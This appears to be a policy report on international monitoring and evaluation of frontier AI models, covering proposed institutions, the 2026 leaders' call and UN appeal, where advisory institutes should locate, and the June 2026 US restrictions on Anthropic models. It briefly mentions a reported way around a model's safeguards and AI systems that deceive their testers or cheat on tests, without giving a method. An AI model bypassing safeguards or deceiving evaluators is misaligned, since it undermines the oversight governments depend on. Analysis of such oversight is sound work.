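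The test ban's separation of data from judgement may be the easiest part of its monitoring to copy for AI. An international centre could collect Level I data on every agreed test of a frontier model: the score, the number of attempts, the software the model worked through, and its token limit. Level II would be the full transcripts. Each government would decide for itself whether the model had crossed a threshold, so the United States and China could both join without letting a UN official judge their companies.

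Sharing Level II data would be riskier for AI than it was for seismology. A seismogram doesn't help anyone build a bomb, but the transcript of a successful cyberattack could help someone repeat it. The centre would probably have to restrict some transcripts to a few cleared specialists, and states without access would have less reason to believe the results. Many states would also need their own equivalent of NORSAR to interpret the data they did receive.

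### Four institutions for advanced AI

The 2023 paper describes four types of international institution that AI might need, which governments could create from scratch or build into existing organisations. Its 11 authors included Yoshua Bengio, Robert Trager and employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, companies whose AI models such institutions would study or help to regulate.

| Institution | Main task | Precedents | Main difficulties |
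|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific consensus on opportunities and risks | The UN's climate panel | Thin research and political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, and possibly monitor compliance | The IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Slow procedures and reluctant states |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Spreading technology that people can misuse |
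| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together for joint work on safety | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to models, and drawing safety staff away from companies |

The UN Scientific Panel now does most of the work proposed for the commission. The other three proposed bodies have no close equivalent, though the network of testing institutes has begun to write guidance that a governance organisation might adopt.

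That organisation would come closest to the test-ban system, though Ho and colleagues leave open whether it would carry out inspections. In the mildest version, states would report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A stricter version would follow ICAO, which checks whether countries regulate aviation properly. States can then refuse flights from countries that fall short, and Ho and colleagues suggest that they could restrict imports of AI in the same way. The strictest version would include inspections of large data centres. It would be harder to get states to agree to more intrusive monitoring.

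The ICAO approach looks the most practical of the three for now. Its inspectors would examine governments' oversight of AI companies, so they would need much less access to the models. However, a country with good laws on paper could pass such an inspection even if its regulators never saw an unreleased model.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 22 leaders support it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa.

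They asked AI companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to consider setting up a new institution that would write standards, make it possible to check compliance, and call governments together once AI capabilities passed certain thresholds.

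The call does not specify the thresholds, and much would depend on how the institution measured them. METR's usual scoring method gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, while two other methods gave 71 and more than 270 hours. If states had agreed to meet once a model's time horizon passed 40 hours, the model would have triggered a meeting only under the other two methods. States could avoid some of this trouble by letting any member call a meeting based on shared data, without waiting for officials to declare that a model had passed the threshold.

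The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and neither did Japan or India, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). By the UN panel's figures, the US and China had 90% of the capacity of the largest known AI computing clusters in 2025. The signatories' countries therefore had at most 10% of that capacity, so they would have very little to inspect even if they agreed on excellent rules.

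Not signing does not always mean opposition. Burnham said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement through the G20. China prefers the UN as the main channel, so it seems unlikely to be outright hostile to a UN institution. The American position is clearer, since the White House accord later that month relies mainly on self-regulation. The leaders left their statement open to further endorsements, but any later signatures are unconfirmed.

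The Group of Scientific Experts also began without some major powers, but the United States attended from the first session and had spent about $450 million on a seismic research programme by 1970. A technical group on AI could start with the countries that signed the call, though it would need American or Chinese developers to take part before it could test much beyond open-weight models.

### Guterres's appeal

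Guterres welcomed the leaders' call. At a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, he then urged member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

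He repeated the appeal at the Security Council the next day. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common methods to evaluate and verify risks, but it quotes no proposal for a new agency. His request resembles the Group's first assignment, which was also about methods.

Other participants in Barbados had different priorities. The summit's call to action was for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of computing power, which resemble the Frontier AI Collaborative. Offering this kind of support might persuade more governments to accept monitoring, since most have no frontier developers and would otherwise gain little from it directly.

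A year is very little time to reach a verified agreement. The test-ban negotiations took more than two years, even after 18 years of technical preparation. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so he will not be in office to push for an agreement. Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale* reports that he will advise his successor to make sure AI is properly regulated, and points to the rivalry between the US and China as an obstacle.

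A year could still be enough to begin the technical work. The Group needed eight years to run its first large test, but it had to design its procedures from scratch and send data by telex. The AI testing institutes have already run three joint exercises. If the second Global Dialogue, in May 2027, led to a standing expert group, its members could test the same open-weight models within months and compare their results before diplomats agreed on any threshold.

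## The case for and against working near a diplomatic centre

The Group of Scientific Experts spent 20 years in the same city as the disarmament diplomats who eventually used its work. An AI policy institute can seek similar contact by opening an office in Geneva, New York, Brussels or Vienna, but it will then be far from most of the companies that build frontier models, and the location may be expensive. Geneva is the best city to examine because it hosts many AI meetings and its UN agencies have recently lost many staff.

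Nearly every government in the world has diplomats in Geneva, within a short tram ride of one another. *Multistakeholder Approaches to AI Governance in Geneva* (Abifadel, Djima and Hamilton, 2025) lists 184 permanent missions, 43 international organisations, 750 NGOs and about 5,000 meetings a year. Swissinfo's *More than 2,800 jobs lost in International Geneva* gives only 29 international organisations, probably because the Swiss foreign ministry uses a narrower definition.

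### Two student studies of Geneva

In the spring of 2025, two groups of master's students at the Geneva Graduate Institute studied Geneva's role in AI governance and came to different conclusions.

*AI Governance Beyond 2025* (Goel, Nilkanth and Singh, 2025) found that Geneva keeps its moral standing but is losing strategic importance. One interviewee called it a "workshop" for developing ideas, while decisions are increasingly made in places such as New York and Riyadh. Abifadel and colleagues reported a strong consensus on Geneva's potential to improve coordination and include more countries.

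The samples were small. Goel and colleagues interviewed three people: a trade law researcher, a UN agency official and an independent consultant. Even if experts were evenly divided, three chosen at random would all agree a quarter of the time, and the students did not choose theirs at random. Abifadel and colleagues did 20 interviews and held a focus group with five participants. They partnered with Microsoft, which already has an office in Geneva, and their recommendations included attracting more technology companies to the city.

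The two findings are compatible, since a city can have unused potential. The three experts in the smaller study also thought Geneva was better placed than New York to connect rich and poor countries. But agreement about potential is weak evidence, particularly when it comes from people who work with Geneva's institutions, and neither study can show that an institute would have more influence there than elsewhere.

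### Informal contact with missions

An adviser in Geneva can have coffee with a delegate, learn that a clause is in trouble and send a page of evidence the same afternoon, while an adviser in another country might not find out until the next draft appears. Meetings can also be short, which suits diplomats. The Simon Institute found that they often can't spare three hours for a training exercise. DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats, holds an informal lunch about AI on the first Tuesday of each month, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI*. DiploFoundation runs Digital Watch, so this is its own description, and it gives no evidence of what the lunches have achieved.

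One objection is that diplomats keep leaving. If an institute briefed each of the 184 missions separately, in three sessions each, and held four sessions a week for 40 weeks a year, it would need about three and a half years to reach them all. If postings last four years and departures are evenly spread, about 43% of the diplomats it briefed would leave before it finished. The institute could go faster by teaching several missions together, though delegates may not want to ask basic questions in front of rivals.

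Rotation has a benefit too. Many diplomats go home to a job in their ministry, where they may have more say over policy than they did in Geneva. An institute that keeps track of where they go and stays in touch gains contacts in capitals.

The objection that capitals make the important decisions is harder to answer. In June 2026 Washington cut off all foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026). No mission in Geneva took part in that decision, and a well-briefed ambassador there could have done little about it. Missions have more influence over the wording of UN texts, especially when a small foreign ministry sends its delegates few instructions.

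### GESDA and the capitals

The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA) has tried to reach national governments from Geneva. The Swiss government launched the foundation in 2019 to prepare diplomats for coming scientific advances. Its main product is a "radar", an online catalogue of the breakthroughs that more than 1,500 scientists expect over the next five, ten and 25 years. GESDA had 12 employees in 2022 and a budget of just over CHF 4 million, most of it from the Swiss government, which promised CHF 3 million a year for ten years.

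In autumn 2023, when GESDA held its third annual summit, Swissinfo's *Technology governance* examined its results. The journalists contacted about twenty missions, including those of countries with leading research centres. Only the British and Japanese missions replied, and both confirmed diplomats were travelling from their capitals for the summit.

The other missions may have planned to send someone without saying so, so the share of missions sending someone could have been anywhere from about 10% to 100%. That range is too wide to show that few governments cared. GESDA expected six foreign ministers.

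Martin Müller, who ran GESDA's work on anticipating scientific advances, told Swissinfo that the foundation couldn't afford to visit every capital. He thought its message was starting to reach some of them through their missions. Supporters of a Geneva office hope for this effect, but GESDA found its impact hard to quantify. The co-director of a Geneva think tank said it would take a few more years to assess what the foundation had achieved. Those years have now passed, so these accounts are weak evidence of GESDA's influence today.

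### What research on distance has found

Researchers have studied the effects of distance much more carefully among scientists than among diplomats. Comparing nearby pairs of scientists with distant ones can mislead, because people who want to work together may choose to live near each other. Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé, in *How do travel costs shape collaboration?*, avoided this problem by studying what happened when a low-cost airline began flying new routes. The number of collaborations between scientists at opposite ends of a new route rose by between 30% and 110%.

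An earlier version of *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?* (2020) put the increase at 50%. It covered chemists between 1991 and 2012, and the airline was Southwest, which flies mainly within the United States. Younger scientists and those more productive than their local colleagues benefited most. An airline might choose routes where travel is already growing, which would exaggerate the effect, though Catalini and colleagues report that their result is robust.

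The study supports meeting in person, but not necessarily moving, since these chemists stayed where they were and bought cheaper tickets. An institute in Oxford or London could likewise fly to Geneva during negotiations, though it would miss the conversations that happen between negotiations.

Long-distance work has also become more common. *The impact of air transport availability on research collaboration* (2018) cites a finding that the average distance between co-authors grew from 334 km in 1980 to 1,553 km in 2009. People are still less likely to work together the farther apart they are, even after researchers account for differences such as scientific quality. *Proximity Matters* (2024), a study of collaboration in AI research, cautions against judging physical distance on its own, because social and institutional closeness also matter. A former ambassador living abroad may therefore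 get a faster reply from a mission than an engineer working across the street from it.

None of these studies measured influence on policy. A delegate who finds an engineer convincing still has to follow their government's instructions, whereas two chemists can write a paper together if they both want to. Even if the 50% increase did apply to diplomacy, the effect might be modest. If two of the 184 missions would have used an institute's evidence anyway, the institute could expect one more to use it.

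### Missions without technical staff

The strongest argument for a Geneva office is that it can help small states. Britain and the United States can ask their own testing institutes about a new model, and large missions can bring in experts from their capitals. A small mission may have one person covering AI along with trade, health and human rights. That person needs someone to tell them, on the day of a meeting, whether a figure in another delegation's speech is still valid.

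In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, the Swiss ambassador Schneider lists many overlapping AI forums and promises to help "less resourced communities" find their way among them. The Swiss government plans to provide this help with DiploFoundation and the Geneva Internet Platform. An institute with technical knowledge could do things that these organisations mostly can't, such as checking a claim about a model against the original test.

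However, an office in Geneva reaches only the states represented there. In 2023, Swissinfo counted 180 of the UN's 193 member states with permanent offices in the city, and it later reported that three more had opened missions. The states still without one are probably among the smallest or poorest, so they may need help most. Even a state with a mission may have nobody free to attend meetings. One expert told Goel and colleagues that participation in Geneva's AI activities is heavily skewed towards wealthy states.

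Abifadel and colleagues recommend hybrid meetings, translation tools, courses in digital skills for diplomats and more events in developing countries. Most of these would help states with no mission in Geneva, and an institute could provide several from anywhere. Once a delegate trusts an adviser, a phone call may work as well as a visit. The office is most useful before then, when the delegate does not yet know the adviser or the subject.

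### Neutral ground for rivals

Switzerland has long presented Geneva as a place where enemies can meet, and rivals still meet there. In February 2026 the city hosted talks on the war in Ukraine and on the confrontation between the United States and Iran, according to The Straits Times' *Once the city of peace, Geneva sees the United Nations' presence fade*. The American envoys attended both sets of talks in a single day, and conflict with Iran broke out soon afterwards.

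One practical advantage of a neutral host is that it is less likely to keep a delegate out. In 1988 the General Assembly moved a debate from New York to Geneva because the United States had refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader. Organisers of a meeting on frontier AI might face the same problem with Chinese or Russian engineers.

But governments that are willing to visit each other don't need a neutral place to meet. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but their presidents made their 2026 agreements in Washington and Shenzhen.

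Neutrality also seems to depend more on the organisation than on the city. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that sets technical standards for communications, is based in Geneva, but one of the experts whom Goel and colleagues interviewed said that China's growing influence in the agency had reduced some Western governments' trust in it. UNIDIR's AI centre would look just as neutral if it moved to Vienna, because its funders are rivals.

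Even the host country takes sides on some questions. At the first Global Dialogue, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 countries that Switzerland chaired in 2026. He said AI should be firmly based on human rights and warned about arbitrary surveillance, according to Swissinfo's *Le sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*. Many people would agree with him, but China is not a member of the coalition and might not regard the speech as neutral.

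An American institute with American donors would still look American in Geneva. If it wants both the US and Chinese governments to trust its measurements, mixed funding, staff from several countries and published test methods will help more than a Swiss office.

### Contact between fields

In an interview with UNIDIR, its director, Robin Geiss, argues for Geneva on the grounds that AI's effects go well beyond traditional security institutions, and that few other places bring together people in security, technology governance, humanitarian work and human rights. Geneva also has the bodies that write technical standards, so someone who studies AI agents could talk to an arms control negotiator and a standards committee on the same day.

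There is some evidence that such meetings spread ideas. *Engineering Serendipity*, by Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, studied 15,817 pairs of scientists who had a chance to meet at a symposium. Some wore badges that recorded their interactions, and the researchers followed their publications for the next six years. Sharing knowledge helped scientific concepts pass between people whose interests partly overlapped, but hindered it between people in the same field, possibly because they were competitors.

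If the study's findings apply to policy, the most useful contacts in Geneva will be between people in related fields. An AI evaluator and a nuclear inspector both decide whether to trust evidence from someone with a reason to cheat. The evaluator and a refugee lawyer may have less in common, although they could usefully discuss how governments use AI at borders. The scientists in the study met at a single organised event, so an institute might get much of the benefit from a good conference instead of a permanent office.

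Geneva's record weakens Geiss's argument. He complains in the same interview that different communities discuss AI in parallel without connecting effectively, yet many of them already work in Geneva. An official with over sixteen years' experience at a UN agency told Goel and colleagues that institutions in the city remain isolated from one another. Abifadel and colleagues found more than 15 important AI events in Geneva and recommended merging some of them. A small institute that tried to attend them all would have little time for research.

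Geiss has an interest in defending the location of his own centre, but his argument is reasonable for an institute that recruits people from several fields to work on a shared problem.

### Engineers and salaries

Geneva has far more diplomats than AI engineers. Abifadel and colleagues describe a disconnect between technology and policy, and Goel and colleagues heard repeatedly that UN agencies lack in-house AI expertise. An institute there that wants to run its own tests will need several engineers, who will miss the daily conversations in which testers in San Francisco learn about new models and new ways to cheat on tests.

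The wider region is stronger for technical hiring than the city. Switzerland has two leading engineering schools, EPFL in nearby Lausanne and another in Zurich, where Google has a large engineering office. But a small charity would compete with Google for their graduates, and Swiss rules make it harder to hire people from outside Europe.

Policy staff are easier to find in Geneva now that the UN is cutting jobs. Dikanska (2026), in *As UN jobs disappear, foreign graduates struggle to stay in Geneva*, reports that the cuts have hit international students who came to the city hoping for a UN career. People who lose jobs at international organisations usually have about two months to find another basis for staying in Switzerland, according to Swissinfo's *What's next?* (2026). An institute could hire experienced negotiators quickly if it could get them permits.

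Everyone an institute hires in Geneva will face high living costs. For this reason, international UN staff there receive an extra 89.4% on top of their basic salary. The UN also pays a large supplement in New York, so the figure does not mean that Geneva is 89.4% more expensive, but it gives an idea of the budget an institute would need to compete with UN salaries. With the same supplement, an employee with a basic salary of $80,000 would cost about $151,500. The Simon Institute's grant from Open Philanthropy, worth about $730,000 a year, would pay for fewer than five such employees, compared with nine without the supplement, and leave nothing for rent.

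### Cuts at the UN

Since 2025 international organisations in Geneva have been losing staff, mainly because the United States and other donors have cut their funding. Published figures for the losses vary, because they count different things:

- More than 3,000 jobs cut or moved elsewhere since 2025, including about a fifth of the city's UN posts. This comes from a Reuters survey that The Straits Times published in May 2026.
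- A fall of more than 2,800 in the number of jobs, from 25,696 in 2024 to just under 23,000 in September 2026, or about 11%. This is a Swiss foreign ministry figure and leaves out NGOs.
- Some 1,305 people laid off, according to the same ministry in July 2026. Others presumably moved with their jobs, retired or left before their posts closed.

Some UN agencies have almost left Geneva. UNAIDS, the UN programme on HIV and AIDS, kept only 19 of its 127 employees there and moved its main office to Bonn, according to Il Post's *Un posto in cui i tagli di Trump all'ONU si stanno sentendo* (2026). The UN's budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, 7% less than in 2025. By July 2026 the UN was no longer planning further cuts for the time being, according to Swissinfo's *Pressure eased on UN layoffs, official says in Geneva* (2026).

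The cuts have mostly affected UN agencies rather than missions, so an institute that trains diplomats still has diplomats nearby to train. A US State Department official told Reuters that Geneva was a sensible place for UN staff to meet member states, though not necessarily for office work that could be done elsewhere. Missions could shrink later if they have fewer meetings to attend.

The losses weaken Geiss's argument more. UNICEF is moving about 70% of its 400 Geneva staff, mostly to Rome, and the International Organization for Migration has sent jobs to Greece, Kenya, Thailand and Panama. AI researchers in Geneva will have fewer humanitarian workers to meet. Those who remain may also be too worried about their jobs to take up a new subject.

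Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, told Reuters that it makes little sense to base so many UN jobs in cities as expensive as Geneva and New York. For the same reason, an institute that wants to help African governments could open an office in Nairobi, which already has a large UN presence. Kenya also belongs to the international testing network.

Switzerland is trying to keep Geneva's position as a diplomatic centre. It has pledged CHF 269 million to support multilateral institutions in the city, and a body set up by the canton and a private foundation have together promised at least CHF 50 million more. Some of this money might eventually go to AI institutes, which would then have one more funder with a strong interest in Geneva's success.

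### The summit of June 2027

Geneva will host the next of the international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park. The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Swiss government's priorities are to use AI to increase prosperity for everyone and to encourage its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Fabiola Gianotti, who led CERN until 2025, is the Swiss delegate for the summit.

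A local institute would have several advantages. The Swiss government is inviting researchers and others to hold preparatory events in the months before the summit. ITU's annual AI for Good conference will take place back to back with it, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026), so many of the same people will be in the city for both. The second Global Dialogue ends in New York seven weeks before the summit, so advisers can explain its results to missions in Geneva while delegates still remember the details.

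To limit costs, Switzerland will not hold a meeting of heads of state and government at the 2027 AI summit in Geneva, according to Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*. The budget is about CHF 6 million, and the government wants companies to contribute. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* reports that sponsors will not be allowed to exert undue influence. Without national leaders present, any large commitment will probably need approval from capitals beforehand.

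The United Arab Emirates will host the summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026). Britain, South Korea, France and India have already hosted it, so an institute that wanted its office near the summit would have to move every year. The summit therefore justifies spending a few months in Geneva, but it is a weak reason to sign a long lease there.

### Adopting the diplomats' priorities

An institute near a diplomatic centre can gradually become less useful. Its staff notice which subjects get quick replies from diplomatic missions, and they may shift their work toward those subjects without any diplomat asking them to. In Geneva, they might end up writing more about development and ethics and less about AI systems that deceive their testers.

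Some of the advice circulating there would push them that way. Abifadel and colleagues recommend that discussions shift "from Risk to Opportunity" and focus more on practical local uses of AI. Digital Watch hopes the Geneva summit will move the debate beyond doom and blind acceleration, and partly blames "alarmist narratives" for the public's loss of confidence in AI. Recent warnings from the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute could easily sound alarmist to such an audience, though they came from officials who test the models.

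Adopting local priorities is sometimes reasonable. Most governments are interested in capacity-building, and an institute that ignored this would deserve to lose its audience. It can change the courses it offers without changing what it reports about the evidence. The danger is that changing the courses leads to changes in the reporting that nobody decided to make.

The Simon Institute is a partial counterexample, because it narrowed its work to AI after two years in Geneva. Its outside donors may have protected it from local pressure, though they also put pressure on it themselves.

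An outsider could check for this kind of drift by collecting everything an institute published in the two years before and the two years after it opened a Geneva office, and counting how much of it dealt with each subject. If the share about loss of control fell, that would not prove that diplomats were the cause, since the evidence or the funding might have changed at the same time. The results could be compared with those for similar institutes that stayed elsewhere. No such study of an AI institute seems to exist.

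### New York, Brussels and Vienna

The other diplomatic centres suit different kinds of work.

| City | Who works on AI there | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | Missions, ITU, UNIDIR | Many fields and many states in one place | Decisions often happen elsewhere, and UN agencies are shrinking |
| New York | The General Assembly, the Security Council, the UN's digital office | Closest to the negotiation of UN resolutions | AI competes with every other crisis, and the US controls visas |
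| Brussels | The EU AI Office and the rest of the European Commission | Officials can write and enforce binding rules | The rules bind companies only in the European market |
| Vienna | Few AI specialists, but many verification experts | Decades of experience in monitoring treaties | No major negotiation on frontier AI |

New York is the better choice for an institute that wants to influence the next UN resolution. Goel and colleagues compare ITU in Geneva with the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in New York. ITU has more technical knowledge, but it works by consensus and can be slow. The New York office has more political influence but depends on other agencies for expertise. An adviser who understands evaluations might therefore be rarer and more useful in New York.

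An institute in Brussels could help officials who have legal power over AI developers. But national leaders make some of the largest decisions, and they don't always meet in the city. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that they held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin in November 2026, with contributions from Geoffrey Hinton and the head of the French developer Mistral, and will return to the subject on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen, in eastern Belgium. Neither guest works in Brussels, and the leaders wanted to hear from them because of what they had done elsewhere.

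Vienna would be a sensible base if states began to negotiate a monitoring agreement. The atomic energy agency and the test-ban commission there employ people who know how to inspect a site, protect secrets and report to governments that distrust one another. The city also hosts the secretariat of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate export controls on weapons and sensitive technology. Until then, an AI institute could learn most of what it needs from staff at these bodies in a few visits.

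## Offices near AI companies and national capitals, and divided sites

If a few visits to Vienna are enough, an AI institute could also visit Geneva and New York only occasionally and base its permanent staff elsewhere. The main candidates are a national capital, where officials decide what companies may do, and the San Francisco area, where OpenAI and Anthropic build their models. An institute can also divide its staff between cities, but it then has to pay for more offices and work harder to keep colleagues informed.

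### GovAI in Washington

GovAI, an AI policy think tank that began at Yale in 2016 and later moved to England, commented on American policy for years without permanent staff in Washington. On 13 November 2026, it announced that it had opened a permanent office there (GovAI, 2026). It hopes to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens over the coming years.

GovAI expects the next few years to be critical for American AI policy, and it thinks the need for expert advice and trained people is growing quickly. Much of its work in Washington is therefore training. It hosted 13 fellows there in autumn 2025 and 17 in summer 2026, each for three months full-time. It also runs a part-time course for people who work in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks. Three groups have completed the course, and a fourth will finish in December 2026.

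A course like this could reach people who write laws that bind AI companies, a power no diplomat in Geneva has. But being close to a government doesn't guarantee influence over it, or even early warning of its decisions. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models by private letter, and an institute a few streets away might have learned about it from the news.

Working in a capital can also change what an institute studies. GovAI's recent American work covers jobs, the cost of building data centres, the military's slow adoption of AI, and cyberattacks on the power grid. Its plans for 2026 included research relevant to US competitiveness. These subjects make sense for Washington, but a Chinese delegate might trust its researchers less on limits that would apply to both countries. GovAI is now legally an American charity with a British subsidiary.

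Institutions can influence policy from a distance. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) notes that GovAI researcher Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models, although GovAI's main office was in England. The EU had set up a formal process that outside experts could join. Living nearby probably helps outsiders more when a government makes decisions privately.

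GovAI can afford to be in two cities. It spent $11.9 million in 2025, about 20% of it (roughly $2.4 million) on facilities and equipment. The facilities and equipment total includes the one-off cost of fitting out a London office after GovAI left Oxford in April 2025, but it is still more than three times the Simon Institute's yearly income from its Open Philanthropy grant.

### The British institute in San Francisco

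In May 2024 the British government announced that the AI Security Institute (AISI) would open an office in San Francisco that summer. According to *Government's trailblazing Institute for AI Safety to open doors in San Francisco*, from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the office would recruit local engineers under a research director, engage with the large AI companies and strengthen ties with the United States. The two countries would also evaluate models together. AISI then had just over 30 people in London.

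Labour won the general election in July. By late August the new government was considering scrapping the office, according to one source quoted in a Reuters report published by Gulf Today as *UK reshapes AI strategy to cut costs* (2024). AISI would have had to pay market rates there, which the report put at more than $100,000 per person. *The UK's AI Policy Pivot*, from the American think tank AEI, claimed that Labour would no longer contribute significantly to the office.

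It is unclear what became of AISI's San Francisco office. In late November 2026 AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, offered workplaces in London and six other British towns and cities but did not mention San Francisco. This does not prove that the office closed, since the page may not list every office. AISI does not seem to have published any account of the office's staff or results, and it is unconfirmed whether the office ever reached its planned size.

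AISI's best-known tests did not obviously depend on having an office near the AI companies, since a tester in London can send tasks over a network to a model that stays on the company's computers. Hiring is a better reason for such an office, because many engineers who know how to test frontier models already live nearby and may not want to move.

Some work has to be done at an AI company's offices. METR's team at Anthropic uses the company's offices and hardware, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. But evaluators who live nearby meet the developers socially and may want jobs with them later, which could make them reluctant to publish harsh findings.

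### Diplomats who move to the technology

Governments can also send diplomats to the companies. In 2017 Denmark became the first country to appoint a technology ambassador to represent the government to large technology companies. The ambassador has a global role and is based in Silicon Valley, with teams there and in Copenhagen and Beijing, according to Digital Watch's *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy Strategy*.

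Other countries followed. Nordot cites a 2023 DiploFoundation study that counted 63 countries with a presence in Silicon Valley, including 24 of the 27 EU members. A "presence" may involve much less than posting an ambassador, and some of these offices probably exist mainly to attract investment.

Casper Klynge, Denmark's first ambassador to Silicon Valley, found that companies varied a good deal. He told the Mountain View Voice (*Denmark’s ambassador to Silicon Valley is articulate, level-headed and done playing nice*, 2018) that some executives still thought the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained millions of Facebook users' data, had nothing to do with them. He considered Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, much more accessible.

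Most of the evidence on what these posts achieve comes from the posts themselves. In *KPI 6*, the Danish ambassador's office reports producing about 20 diplomatic cables and analyses a year, against a target of at least ten, but the count does not show whether anyone in the ministry acted on them. *KPI 4* credits the office with arranging a meeting between a Danish minister and Atom Computing, a quantum computing company that later put its European offices in Copenhagen, though the company might have chosen the city anyway.

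Outside researchers have mostly described how the posts work. The USC Center on Public Diplomacy, for example, published an account of fieldwork in the San Francisco area on how diplomats and technology companies deal with each other. Such research can show what a technology ambassador does, but not whether the post led the government to make better decisions. No independent evaluation of the Danish post seems to exist.

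Through these offices, a monitoring institute's testers near San Francisco could brief representatives of up to 63 countries, almost a third of the UN's members, without leaving the area. The representatives could forward the findings to their capitals, though few of them would help negotiate a UN text. The diplomats also have no right to see an unreleased model, so they need testers as much as their colleagues in Geneva do.

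### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the public version, with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) describes the order as a requirement to get US permission before giving any foreign national access.

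Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, according to an analysis by the University of Surrey, so it switched both models off for all customers. Its other models stayed online.

The order came after a company reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that CNN learned the company was Amazon. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

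| Dates in 2026 | Who could use the two models | What a tester in Geneva could use |
|---|---|---|
| From 12–13 June | No customers | Anthropic's other models, and those of other companies |
| From 26 June | Selected American companies and agencies, for Mythos 5 only | The same as before |
| From 1 July | The public for Fable 5, and approved organisations for Mythos 5 | Fable 5, but Mythos 5 only with approval |

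The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to work with the government on standards for future models. Some early partners kept access to an older model, Mythos Preview, while the restrictions were in place, according to TNW's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that even some analysts at the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic spying, were told they would lose Mythos 5. The EU lost access days after Anthropic offered it. The London think tank Chatham House argued in *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) that shutting out allies and foreign testing institutes weakens the evidence countries would need in a shared crisis.

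There is a reasonable case for restricting a model that can break into computer networks until the government knows whether the model's safeguards work. But a restriction based on nationality also stops foreign evaluators from helping to test those safeguards.

### British testers lose access and get it back

A second dispute followed when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American organisations had access, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only days earlier, so at first this looked like it might be one company's decision.

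Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior US official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited several weeks of talks with the US government and the companies, including at a Scottish country house and the UN General Assembly in New York, according to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

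An office in San Francisco could not have settled this dispute, because the request came from Washington. Diplomacy seems to have helped the testers keep working, which is a good reason to have people who can do both testing and diplomacy. Governments are better placed to do this, since few charities could get a minister to take up their case in New York.

Narayan was cautious about how long the access would last, saying in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", according to TNW. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thought withholding the model set a worrying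 precedent because AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart.

### Planning for a nationality rule

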